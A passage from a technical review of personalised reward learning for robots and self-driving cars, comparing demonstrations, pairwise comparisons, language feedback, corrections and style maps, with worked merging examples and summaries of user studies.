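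Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, leave out the reward model. They use direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models, which treats the policy itself as a statement of what the user likes:

score of a motion = λ × ln(its probability under the adjusted policy / its probability under the original policy)

Training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the user's answers. A higher setting of λ keeps the policy closer to the original. Suppose the original policy merges briskly half the time and gently half the time, and the passenger picks the gentle merge in 83% of comparisons. If we treat each merge as a single action, the adjusted policy will merge gently 83% of the time at λ = 1 and 96% of the time at λ = 0.5.

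Vatsa and colleagues apply this to diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of actions over many small steps. Their method adds up the change in probability over all these steps. It assumes that if a person prefers one trajectory to another, each action in it is probably better than the matching action in the other. If a passenger preferred a drive because of how the car merged, despite the hard braking beforehand, that preference would encourage the braking too. In tests on long manipulation tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones and still worked well when 30% of the answers were wrong.

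### Average raters and one person

A policy can learn from comparisons without learning what any particular user wants. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged how well the robot did an assigned task, and the network learned one reward from all their answers. *SmoothVLA* (2026) describes human answers as expensive and slow to collect, and instead generates comparisons automatically to make a large policy's movements smoother.

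*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program, here to teach a robot how to move through crowds. The program favors a clip without a collision over one with a collision. If both clips or neither has a collision, it favors the one in which the robot gets closer to its goal. Coming too close to pedestrians only weakens this preference, from 70% to 62% at the lowest. The rules are a reasonable attempt at general good manners, but a pedestrian who wants the robot to go slowly and keep its distance cannot change them.

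Making a method robust to bad answers can work against personalisation. Vatsa and colleagues count disagreement between raters among the errors their method should withstand. This does no harm if every answer comes from one user. But if seven out of ten raters prefer gentle merges and three prefer brisk ones, their pooled answers look just like those of a single person who wants gentle merges and gets 30% of the answers wrong. The better the method ignores these apparent errors, the less the car learns about what the other three raters want.

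## Combining imperfect demonstrations with comparisons

A new user's first few answers to comparison questions are more useful if the robot already knows something about that user. Grouping methods take this knowledge from other people, who may want something else. The user's own demonstrations are more personal, and even a clumsy one can show roughly what the user is trying to do. Palan and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as complementary because a comparison is more accurate than a demonstration but provides less information. Combining them works well when the demonstrations are merely imprecise, but if they are misleading, some of the user's answers must go toward correcting what the robot learned from them.

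### A first belief from demonstrations

DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, has two stages. The user demonstrates the task, and the robot turns the demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξₙ into a belief over the weights:

belief(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)]), where w has length at most 1

β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The robot then asks the user to compare trajectories and updates this belief after each answer, much as in the algorithm of Sadigh and colleagues.

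The formula favours weights under which the demonstrations earn a high reward. It omits the Boltzmann model's sum over all the other trajectories the person could have shown, which is hard to compute when there are many. The formula can therefore favour weights that give some other trajectory a much higher reward than the demonstrated one. This makes the robot's first belief rough, and the robot relies on its questions to refine it.

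Palan and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on three tasks. After seeing one demonstration, a robot learned as much from ten questions as a robot with no demonstration learned from 30 when driving, 35 when landing a spacecraft and 20 when reaching for a goal with a robot arm.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for landing, but for driving they helped only during the first ten questions. On the arm task, three were worse than one but better than none. The researchers' explanation is that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, so extra ones made the robot more certain of less accurate weights.

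A program produced the demonstrations by planning its motion to maximise the same reward it used to answer the questions. It could plan badly, but it had no habits and never changed from driver to passenger. Even so, two extra demonstrations slowed the robot's learning on the arm.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reports a larger simulation of a similar combination. Each of 500 simulated users gave a robot arm one demonstration and answered ten questions. The robot learned more from both sources than from the demonstration alone, and it learned faster when it chose its questions for information gain than when it chose them at random.

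A demonstration can also help during the questions. In a variant that Palan and colleagues call iterated correction, the user ranks two new trajectories together with their own demonstration, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one reasonable motion. With a poor demonstration, ten such questions taught the robot as much as well over 25 ordinary ones in the driving task and roughly 20 in the landing task. The gain was smaller with a good demonstration, because the robot then has trouble finding anything better to show.

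### Teaching a real arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch arm to bring its gripper close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each participant gave five demonstrations with a keyboard for IRL, then gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions for DemPref. The robot learned a policy in simulation from each of the two rewards, and the participants watched the real arm carry out both policies in a changed scene.

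Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). The researchers had set the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well either way. The difference therefore probably reflects something the simulated user did not face, such as the keyboard. One participant wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot."

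In many cases, the IRL robot did not try to reach the goal. It had overestimated how much users cared about avoiding the block. In one test scene the block was closer than before, so keeping away from it earned more of the learned reward than reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes would have helped IRL. IRL therefore failed partly because, again, several rewards fit the same scene. The 15 questions seem to have reduced this ambiguity.

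Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot needed about 45 seconds to compute each question, so participants waited more than 11 minutes in total for the 15 questions, and several complained. One also found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

In the study, one demonstration and 15 questions worked better than five demonstrations. But the study had no condition with comparisons alone, so it does not show that the one demonstration helped. Only the simulations provide evidence that it does. The researchers also told participants what the robot should do, so the study tests how well DemPref works when demonstrations are clumsy, not when users want something other than what they show.

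Bıyık and colleagues later combined this work with their research on easier questions in a single journal paper. No participant in its user studies tried the complete method. The Fetch study used volume removal to choose questions, and the participants who preferred questions chosen by information gain had given no demonstrations.

### Should demonstrations come first?

The journal paper also contains a theorem about the order. It states that a robot learns at least as much about the weights if it receives the demonstrations before it chooses its questions as it does in the reverse order. The user would give the same demonstrations either way, so their information counts equally on both sides of the proof. This leaves one inequality:

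information from questions chosen after the demonstrations ≥ information from questions chosen without them

where both sides measure what the answers add to the demonstrations.

With one question, this is true by definition, because the robot picks the question with the highest information gain given the demonstrations. With several questions, the proof is not enough to establish the inequality, because the robot chooses one question at a time and the best next question may not belong to the best pair. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions one at a time by information gain has no theoretical guarantee, withdrawing the guarantee they gave in 2019.

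A small example shows how the inequality can fail. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to mind or not mind passing close to lorries, and the same goes for hard braking. The passenger never errs, and the robot can ask two questions from a list of three:

- Does the passenger mind being close to lorries?
- Does the passenger mind hard braking?
- Does the passenger prefer a fast merge that passes close to a lorry and brakes hard, or a slower merge that does neither?

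In the third question, 75% of passengers would pick the slower merge, because anyone who minds either thing picks it. The answers to the two simple questions are harder to predict, so a robot that asks before it has seen any driving chooses those two and learns both tastes for certain.

Suppose the robot first watches the passenger drive, and the driving reveals each taste correctly 70% of the time. If the driving suggests that the passenger minds neither lorries nor braking, there is a 30% chance that they mind lorries, a 30% chance that they mind braking and a 51% chance that they mind at least one. The combined question now has the least predictable answer, so the robot asks it first. Its two questions then provide 1.50 bits of information on average, whereas the two simple questions would provide 1.76. In 30% of these cases, the robot is still unsure about one of the tastes, so on average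 it knows less than if it had skipped the demonstrations.

Such cases may be rare in practice. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with random rewards on each of four tasks, and combined one demonstration with 15 questions, putting the demonstration either before or after the questions. Putting it first was consistently but only slightly better. Ignoring the demonstration was much worse, especially when the robot had asked few questions. So the theorem is a reasonable rule of thumb for users who demonstrate and answer by the same weights. The simulated users did so because each one's demonstration was the available trajectory with the highest reward for that user.

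### Ten misleading drives

The user in the merging example does not meet this condition. The robot needs about ten of that user's answers, on average, to cancel ten misleading drives. Even if the user picked the gentle merge every time, the robot would need seven answers before it favoured the right weights.

A robot that follows the complete algorithm, including the rule for when to stop, would not ask any questions. After ten drives, it is so certain of what the person wants that a comparison between the brisk merge and the gentle one would provide less than 0.0001 bits of information. That is less than the penalty of 0.1 bits per question, so the robot would go straight to merging briskly.

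Asking first would not help this user either. Bayes' theorem gives the same belief for the same drives and answers in any order. Starting from even odds, the robot would typically stop after two gentle answers, and the ten drives would then outweigh them. Information gain cannot reveal the problem, because the robot calculates it using the same assumption about what the demonstrations mean.

The designer can limit the damage by giving demonstrations a low β_D. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 in most of their experiments, while comparisons effectively had a coefficient of 1. If the robot in the merging example discounted drives by the same factor of 50, ten drives would raise its belief in the driving weights only from 50% to 55%. One gentle answer would then bring its belief in the passenger weights to 80%.

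But the discount applies to every user. Someone who does want the car to copy their driving would also get only 55% from ten drives, compared with 83% from one answer. The designer has to choose β_D before knowing which kind of user will be in the car. Bıyık and colleagues do not settle how many demonstrations to use or which ones help.

### Training on both sources at once

When the reward is a neural network, training in stages has a further risk. The network may forget what it learned from the demonstrations while it trains on comparisons, as Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. (A Bayesian belief like DemPref's does not have this problem.) Their method, LEOPARD, trains the network on both sources together. It treats a demonstration as the winner of a comparison with all the robot's own attempts:

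P(demonstration wins) = exp(βR(demonstration)) / [exp(βR(demonstration)) + Σ exp(βR(ξ))], with the sum running over the robot's attempts ξ

This avoids a sum over every feasible trajectory. The user can also rank the demonstrations or supply failed ones, which the method treats as worse than the robot's attempts. In tests with computer-generated feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed training in stages when there was little feedback of either kind.

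The demonstrations in those tests came from programs trained on the true reward. If a person's demonstrations didn't match what they want, LEOPARD's central assumption would be false. In the merging example, the method would treat the user's brisk drives as better than every merge the car attempts, including the gentle one the user wants as a passenger. A user who knew about the mismatch could label their own drives as failures, but many students in the disguised-driving experiment could not recognise their own driving.

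How much the demonstrations count also depends on how many there are. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, analyse a simple case with a fixed set of options. They show that training in stages amounts to adding two rewards, one learned from demonstrations and one from comparisons. Their joint method instead averages two policies and gives more weight to the source with more data. This is sensible if both sources reflect the same wishes, because the larger sample is usually more reliable.

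When demonstrations and comparisons disagree, the joint method gives more weight to whichever is easier to collect. Suppose a car has recorded 100 drives, 83 of them with a brisk merge, while the passenger has picked the gentle merge in 10 of 12 comparisons. If the reward learned from the drives is added to the reward learned from the comparisons, the two cancel almost exactly, and the car merges briskly about half the time. Under the joint method, it merges briskly (83 + 2) / 112 = 76% of the time. A car can record drives all year without bothering anyone, so under this method the passenger's answers would count for less and less.

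Li and colleagues tested their method on three simulated walking and running robots, where it outperformed training in stages. The demonstrations were better than any of the motions in the comparisons. For the one-legged Hopper, the demonstrations scored about 3,560 points on average, while the preferred motions in the comparisons scored about 3,020. These results support joint training when demonstrations are the better source, which is the reverse of the merging example.

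### Finding what the demonstrations neglected

A demonstration may be reliable about one feature and useless about another. Someone guiding an arm that carries coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. A single β cannot describe this person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own coefficient:

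P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

When a feature's coefficient is near zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about its weight.

To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person who attends to the laptop tends to keep a similar distance from it, while someone who forgets about it passes at varying distances. The researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation in the person's demonstrations. A language model first removes features that hardly anyone would care about, such as the distance to an apple.

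Wide variation can also mean that the user does not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop. The robot cannot distinguish this from neglect using the demonstrations alone, so it has to ask the user.

In this version of the method, the robot names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real Franka arm by hand after the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021, and worsened by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

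Most of this benefit seems to come from how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it had named a feature, it treated them mainly as evidence about that feature. When it weighted them in the ordinary way instead, the reward got worse in this condition too, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the feature-focused weighting to the other two conditions, the three no longer differed significantly. Additional demonstrations from willing participants therefore made the reward worse unless the robot used them mainly to learn about a specific feature.

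### Repairing the belief and asking about the gaps

Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons in a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot begins with a belief from demonstrations, as in DemPref, and approximates it with a normal distribution. It then edits this belief according to how well the demonstrations covered each feature:

- For features that the user demonstrated consistently, it keeps what it learned.
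- For neglected features, it erases what it learned, so that no weight is more likely than another.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.

A robot that chooses questions by information gain will then ask about the neglected features without further instruction, because it is most uncertain about those. The robot can also tell the user which feature to focus on, in which case it treats the answer as evidence about that feature only.

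The researchers simulated an arm carrying either coffee or a sharp utensil past objects and a person. Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. The researchers then measured the true reward of the motions the robot rated highest. On average, the repaired belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two neglected features.

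The researchers also ran the learned motions on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the standard method still took the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the repaired method did. The repair made no visible difference when the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, because the available motions differed so much in how they pointed it that even random questions were enough.

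This correction depends on the robot correctly identifying which features the person neglected. If it wrongly classes a feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and needs the person's answers to rebuild it. In the simulations, when users had neglected one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward later got worse because the robot learned about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

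In the coffee-carrying study, 12 people answered questions with and without the repair, and with and without explanations. The repair and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for each), and using them together worked best. Participants found questions with an explanation easier to answer but did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

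This study tests only the last part of the method. A program supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants. The researchers told the robot which feature the program had neglected and told the participants how the robot should carry the coffee. The results show that people can fill a known gap with a few answers, but not that a robot can find the gaps in a real person's demonstrations and fill them with that person's own preferences.

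### How much effort each takes

The second paper also compares its participants' workload with that of the people who guided the arm by hand in the first. It uses answers from the conditions with explanations in both studies, with 12 people in each group.

| Reported workload (0 to 100) | Answering questions | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
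| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was significant. That difference may determine whether someone with little arm strength can teach the robot at all. But there is no good evidence here that comparing motions takes less thought than demonstrating them.

The two groups also did different amounts of work. Before each workload rating, one group answered 20 questions and the other gave six demonstrations after three practice ones. A demonstration took about 15 to 17 seconds. Each question involves watching two motions and choosing between them, so the questions may well have taken longer in total. The complaints about waiting in the Fetch study suggest that a slow computer can offset much of the physical effort the user saves.

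### Consistent habits escape the repair

Merker and colleagues look for inconsistency, but what a person does can differ consistently from what they want. A driver who wants a larger gap but always leaves a small one produces very little variation in the gap, so the robot would conclude that the driving clearly shows what this person wants, and keep its belief.

In the merging example, progress and gap each take the value 1.0 or 0.2. A driver who merges briskly 83% of the time and one who merges gently 83% of the time both produce a variance of 0.09 in each feature. A driver who chose at random would produce 0.16. The variance can therefore help identify a driver who pays no attention to the gap, but it cannot distinguish the brisk driver from the gentle one or show whether either wants something different as a passenger.

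The repair could even make such a mismatch harder to correct, because the robot asks more about neglected features and less about those it treats as already learned, such as the gap. If it also tells the user to focus on the distance to lorries, it will ignore anything the user's answers show about gaps.

Neither paper tests this case. The simulated users chose at random with respect to the features they neglected, so their errors had no consistent direction. A mismatch that changes with the situation would be easier to detect. For example, someone who leaves small gaps only when late for work varies more from drive to drive, so the robot might flag the gap.

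The editing step could still help if something other than variance triggered it. A designer could have the car erase what it learned about speed and following distance, which the driving studies suggest people often want to change, and keep what it learned about staying in lane. In the merging example, this would return the robot to even odds, so two gentle answers would be enough to convince it. But users who want the car to drive as they do would have to answer the same questions.

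A less drastic remedy is for the robot to assume from the start that a mismatch is possible and that driving alone can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Suppose the robot assumes a 20% chance that a user who drives by (0.8, 0.6) wants the car to use (0.6, 0.8). After ten brisk drives the chance is still 20%, so asking is still useful, and the first question about the two merges provides 0.23 bits. One gentle answer raises the probability of a mismatch to 55%, a second to 86% and a third to 97%. The user has to give about three answers instead of more than ten, though none of these studies has tried this with real drivers.

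## Where comparisons mislead, and other ways to tell a robot

A few comparisons can correct what a robot learned from misleading drives, but only if the answers reflect what the passenger wants. The passenger may judge a merge from a clip that doesn't convey how the merge feels, or care about something the robot does not measure. The robot can also misread an accurate answer if it has the wrong model of how people judge clips.

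### Watching a merge and riding through one

A clip shows where a car goes but not how hard it brakes. If a passenger dislikes jolts but the clips don't show them, the passenger will answer like someone who does not mind jolts. The robot will then give jolts a weight near zero, and more clips will only make it more certain of that weight.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, discuss a related worry that software that judges robot arms from video lacks information about force, touch and sound. They reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without those signals. This is reassuring for tabletop tasks, where a spill is easy to see, but it is weaker evidence about passengers, who feel changes of speed.

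A direct test would show people the same merge both as a clip and as a ride, but none of the driving studies described earlier did this. It is safer to ask people after real rides, as the exoskeleton researchers did with gaits, although the traffic will rarely be the same twice.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

The usual choice rule adds up the reward earned during each clip, a sum known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. When actions have predictable results,

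regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

Their example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip starts, but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 5 for a scrape.

| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward during the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
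|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher partial return, and at β = 1 the choice rule predicts that 99% of people will pick it. But the escape has lower regret, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would consider it better. If a user picks the escape, a robot that assumes people choose by partial return could conclude that the user likes scraping walls.

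Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose between clips based on regret, unlimited answers are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. If people choose based on partial return, this isn't guaranteed in some cases, such as when they never make mistakes or each clip contains a single step. The researchers also collected people's choices in a simple grid world. Regret predicted those choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's wishes more closely.

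The regret model assumes that people recognise the best course of action when they see it, which a novice may not do. It also assumes that they favour good decisions over lucky outcomes, but a passenger might prefer the ride that turned out well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

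The two models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over. Two complete merges from the same starting point nearly meet these conditions. The one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used are riskier because they can start anywhere and stop just before something important happens.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the robot assumes they answer by partial return. The robot then learns how much each action loses compared with the best one available, and mistakes that for the reward. That loss depends on what the car could have done instead, so what the robot learned may not carry over to different traffic.

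### What the robot does not measure

Suppose a passenger cares only about keeping away from lorries, but the robot measures only progress and gap. A lorry is next to the brisk merge in half of the robot's questions and next to the gentle merge in the other half. The passenger always avoids the lorry, so they pick each merge half the time, and the robot concludes that they weight progress and gap equally. More answers like these would not change that conclusion, even though they are all accurate.

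A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing something the person cares about. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes earlier methods that check how well the rewards a robot can represent explain a person's input, and flag any input that none of them explains. In the lorry example, the robot could repeat a few questions. A passenger with no preference would often change their answer, while one who was avoiding lorries would give the same answer each time.

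The robot still has to find out what it is missing. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, people watch two full trajectories and compare them along several axes that they can name in their own words, such as speed or smoothness. A single network takes the name of an axis as input and scores a trajectory on that axis. A passenger could therefore type "distance from lorries" even if no engineer had defined that feature. This works only for wishes that people are aware of and can put into words, and the network needs recordings in which the distance varies.

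### Motions too bad to show

Comparisons rank motions well but give little information about how much worse one is than another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) identifies this as a problem for safety, which depends on how bad a motion is as well as where it ranks.

Suppose a passenger's reward for a near miss is either 0 or −100. In both cases they would pick the brisk merge, worth 0.76, over the near miss more than 99.9% of the time, so a few answers are not enough for the car to tell the two values apart. Now suppose a bold merge is worth 1.00 if it succeeds but has a 1% chance of ending in a near miss. Its average reward is 0.99 if a near miss is worth 0, and −0.01 if it is worth −100. The gentle merge is worth 0.92, so the car should choose the bold merge in the first case and the gentle one in the second.

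A real car cannot stage near misses to learn what a person wants, but leaving bad motions out of the data also causes errors. Tian and colleagues tested three general reward models, which score a robot's behaviour from video and a written instruction. They used recordings of real robots that human evaluators had already scored, and counted how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator. Guessing would match the evaluator on 50% of pairs. The models matched on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools.

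The models tended to reward progress and overlook harm. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, because robot datasets consist mostly of successes and developers often filter out failures.

To test this, they gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped, but adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt.

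These models estimate what evaluators in general would think, so the experiment does not test personalisation directly. But a robot that has shown its user only pleasant merges has a similar gap in its data. The reward values it learns for anything worse are guesses, and the policy may end up exploiting a wrong one.

People can judge a bad motion without the robot carrying it out. In *CHOP* (2026), annotators compare paths drawn over a mobile robot's camera view and pick the safer or more appropriate one. The method leaves out pairs that an annotator labels "both bad", which avoids forcing a choice that means little but discards the information that both paths were bad. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) notes that people make mistakes when two motions are equally undesirable, and cites a test in which PEBBLE's performance fell by 20% when 10% of the answers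 were wrong.

Another remedy is to ask whether safety was the reason for a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), users give reasons for their choices, and the method treats a choice made for safety as a stronger preference. If it trains the reward model to predict a safety choice with 95% probability and any other choice with 75%, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the chosen option's reward exceeds the rejected option's by 2.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. But the designer picks these percentages, so they reflect the designer's view of how much safety matters, which may differ from the user's.

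### When events change what a passenger wants

Basu describes a passenger who wants the car to slow down and let another car merge. The other car cuts in closely and then drives slowly, and the annoyed passenger now wants to speed up and overtake it. Both wishes are genuine, but a robot that assumes one fixed reward will treat the change as an error.

In the merging example, suppose a passenger uses the weights (0.6, 0.8) when calm and (0.8, 0.6) when annoyed, and is annoyed during half of the questions. The two sets of answers cancel out, as in the pooled data from drivers with opposite tastes, so the robot cannot use separate questions to tell this passenger from someone who weights progress and gap equally.

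Basu's remedy is to link the questions. The user first watches a clip that may affect their mood, such as one in which another car cuts in. They then choose between two ways to continue, and next between two ways to continue from the one they picked. The robot learns one set of weights for each mood, plus a rule for how events change the mood:

P(mood) ∝ exp(γ · Φ(what just happened)), with separate weights γ for each mood

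If the passenger in the example picks the brisk merge 83% of the time after another car cuts in and the gentle one 83% of the time otherwise, the pattern is now visible.

Learning both moods and the rule that switches between them takes many answers. Basu simulated users who never made mistakes. After 600 linked questions, alignment was 0.84 for one mood, 0.74 for the other and 0.60 for the switching rule. Choosing questions at random did about as well, except on the second mood, where alignment was only 0.62.

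Ten people then tested the method in simulated driving, starting from weights the robot had already learned from 50 linked questions. They gave their highest ratings to rides based on the weights learned for the two moods. But those two sets of weights were nearly the same. Their average rewards differed by only 6% to 12%, depending on the person, and the ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Basu's explanation is that the questions mostly taught the robot what legal driving looks like. The study is therefore evidence that the method can learn acceptable driving, but it does not show whether linked questions can capture a real change of mood.

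### Asking which feature decided the choice

Even an accurate answer about a stable preference gives the robot at most one bit of information and leaves out the reason, so the robot can make mistakes like the one about white vans. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* asks people for their reasons too, in ordinary language. It trains the reward model to score motions on what the reason mentions and to give less weight to the rest.

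Basu used a simpler version with a fixed list of features. After each comparison, the robot asks which feature mattered most, and assumes that

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β wᵢ × |difference in feature i|)

The brisk and gentle merges differ by 0.8 on both features, so at β = 10 a passenger with the weights (0.6, 0.8) will name the gap 83% of the time. If they pick the gentle merge and name the gap, the robot's belief in those weights rises from 50% to 96%, compared with 83% after the comparison alone.

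Ten students answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with an added feature question. In ten new scenes, they chose between the driving learned from each set and preferred the version learned with feature questions 74% of the time. That version was learned from up to twice as many answers, so the study does not show that a feature question is more useful than a second comparison.

The extra question may also make the comparisons more reliable. In a small pilot, Basu estimated a rationality coefficient of 5.65 for comparisons with feature questions and 1.6 for those without. If two motions differ in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 94% of the time with the first coefficient and 69% with the second. Participants thought the feature questions helped them compare. But the robot had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to judge.

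Not everyone knows why they prefer a motion. In simulations, letting users answer "I don't know" improved learning. But when the robot accounted for such answers in choosing its questions, most of the benefit of feature questions disappeared. The method also needs features that the user can understand, which rules out most features that a neural network learns.

### Telling the robot what to change

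With comparative language, the user watches one motion and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". A choice among six such remarks provides up to 2.6 bits of information.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a network to represent motions and remarks as lists of numbers in the same space. If one motion is faster than another, the difference between their lists should point in the same direction as the list for "move faster". Adding a remark's list to that of the motion the user has just watched therefore gives the robot a list for an imaginary, improved motion.

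The robot treats the improved motion as the winner of a comparison with the original. It also assumes that the user mentioned the change that mattered most, so the improved motion should beat the motions that other remarks would have produced.

Ten people used both methods to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. They gave feedback 20 times with each method.

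| Measure | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Satisfied with adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Satisfied with convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Language scored 23.9% higher on average across the survey's attributes. Each response took 11.3% less time, including typing, because people had only one motion to watch. They also rated the motions the arm learned from language more highly over the course of the session.

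Both methods used randomly chosen motions, so comparisons did not benefit from well-chosen questions. Yang and colleagues had to collect 321 motions in advance and pair them with nearly 500 sentences, and the system is limited to the objects in that data. Because the researchers told participants to avoid the pan, speed was the main thing left to personal taste.

### Correcting a motion under way

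A user can also correct the robot while it is moving, by pushing an arm off its path or pressing a car's accelerator. The robot can treat this as a comparison in which the user preferred the corrected motion to the planned one. Suppose a car starts a brisk merge and the passenger slows it into the middling merge. At β = 10, this correction raises the robot's belief in the passenger weights from 50% to 69%. Asking the passenger to compare the brisk and gentle merges would raise it more, but the robot would have to choose that question first.

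*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites work from 2018 on learning from physical corrections one feature at a time. *OHP-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea, interpreting a person's interventions as preferences while a real robot arm learns by trial and error. In one task, the arm has to press a bell, which it can do safely by approaching from above.

The user makes corrections during real motion, so they can respond to what they feel. But corrections bring back some of the problems of demonstrations. The user needs the strength and skill to make them, and has to act quickly. A passenger who takes over the pedals may also correct the car towards the way they drive instead of the way they want to be driven.

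### Choosing a style directly

Users who know what they want may not need the robot to infer it. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) gives the user a map of driving styles. The user clicks a point on the map, and the car adopts that style in every task it has learned.

To build the map, a network learns from demonstrations to describe each drive by its task and its style. People label groups of drives with similar styles, including the extremes, such as driving fast and close to other cars. Training places the extremes in the corners of a square and arranges the other styles between them. The map lets a user combine high speed with a large gap to other cars, which the presets in Tesla's cars do not.

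The researchers compared the map with questions chosen for information gain. They assigned each participant a target speed and following distance to reach on a highway and at an intersection, and counted the clicks or answers this took. Ten people tried both methods without practice, and another ten first had ten minutes to practise with each.

| | No practice | Ten minutes' practice |
|---|---|---|
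| Average clicks on the map | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Average answers to comparisons | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Significance of the difference | p = 0.28 | p < 0.01 |
| People who preferred the map | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Even without practice, six of the ten people reached their target with a single click in at least one of the two tasks. With comparisons, one answer was enough only once. After practice, the map was also more accurate. One participant complained that the comparisons often offered either more speed and more distance or less of both, when they needed more of one and less of the other. But some people preferred to answer questions, and one liked being able to "just observe and then decide".

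These participants knew their target before they started, which favours the map. A passenger who does not know what they want, or cannot recognise their own driving, might confidently click on the wrong style. Comparisons require less self-knowledge because the passenger only has to recognise a better ride.

Nemlekar and colleagues suggest using the map when people want to change the style often, for example when they are running late, and comparisons when they want to set it once. The map could also help when a passenger's mood changes, since an annoyed passenger could move the point instead of waiting for the car to infer the change.

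The map becomes harder to build as the number of style dimensions grows. A map with two dimensions needs labelled demonstrations of four extremes, one with three needs eight, and one with six needs 64. Separate sliders would need only two extremes each, or 12 for six dimensions, but someone would have to decide which extremes belong to which slider. Users also complained that the map's axes had no labels.

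### Can users tell whether the robot has improved?

All these methods change the robot's behaviour in response to feedback, and can make it worse. Users who notice can reject or correct the change. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether 280 people recruited online would notice.

The participants supervised a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. The researchers told them how many points each event was worth. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system replaced the agent's policy with whichever ready-made alternative best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. They knew that an update could make the agent worse.

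Updates often failed to improve the policy. In a control group that had to accept every update without seeing a demonstration, the new policy was better in only 65% of cases when averaged over 18 boards.

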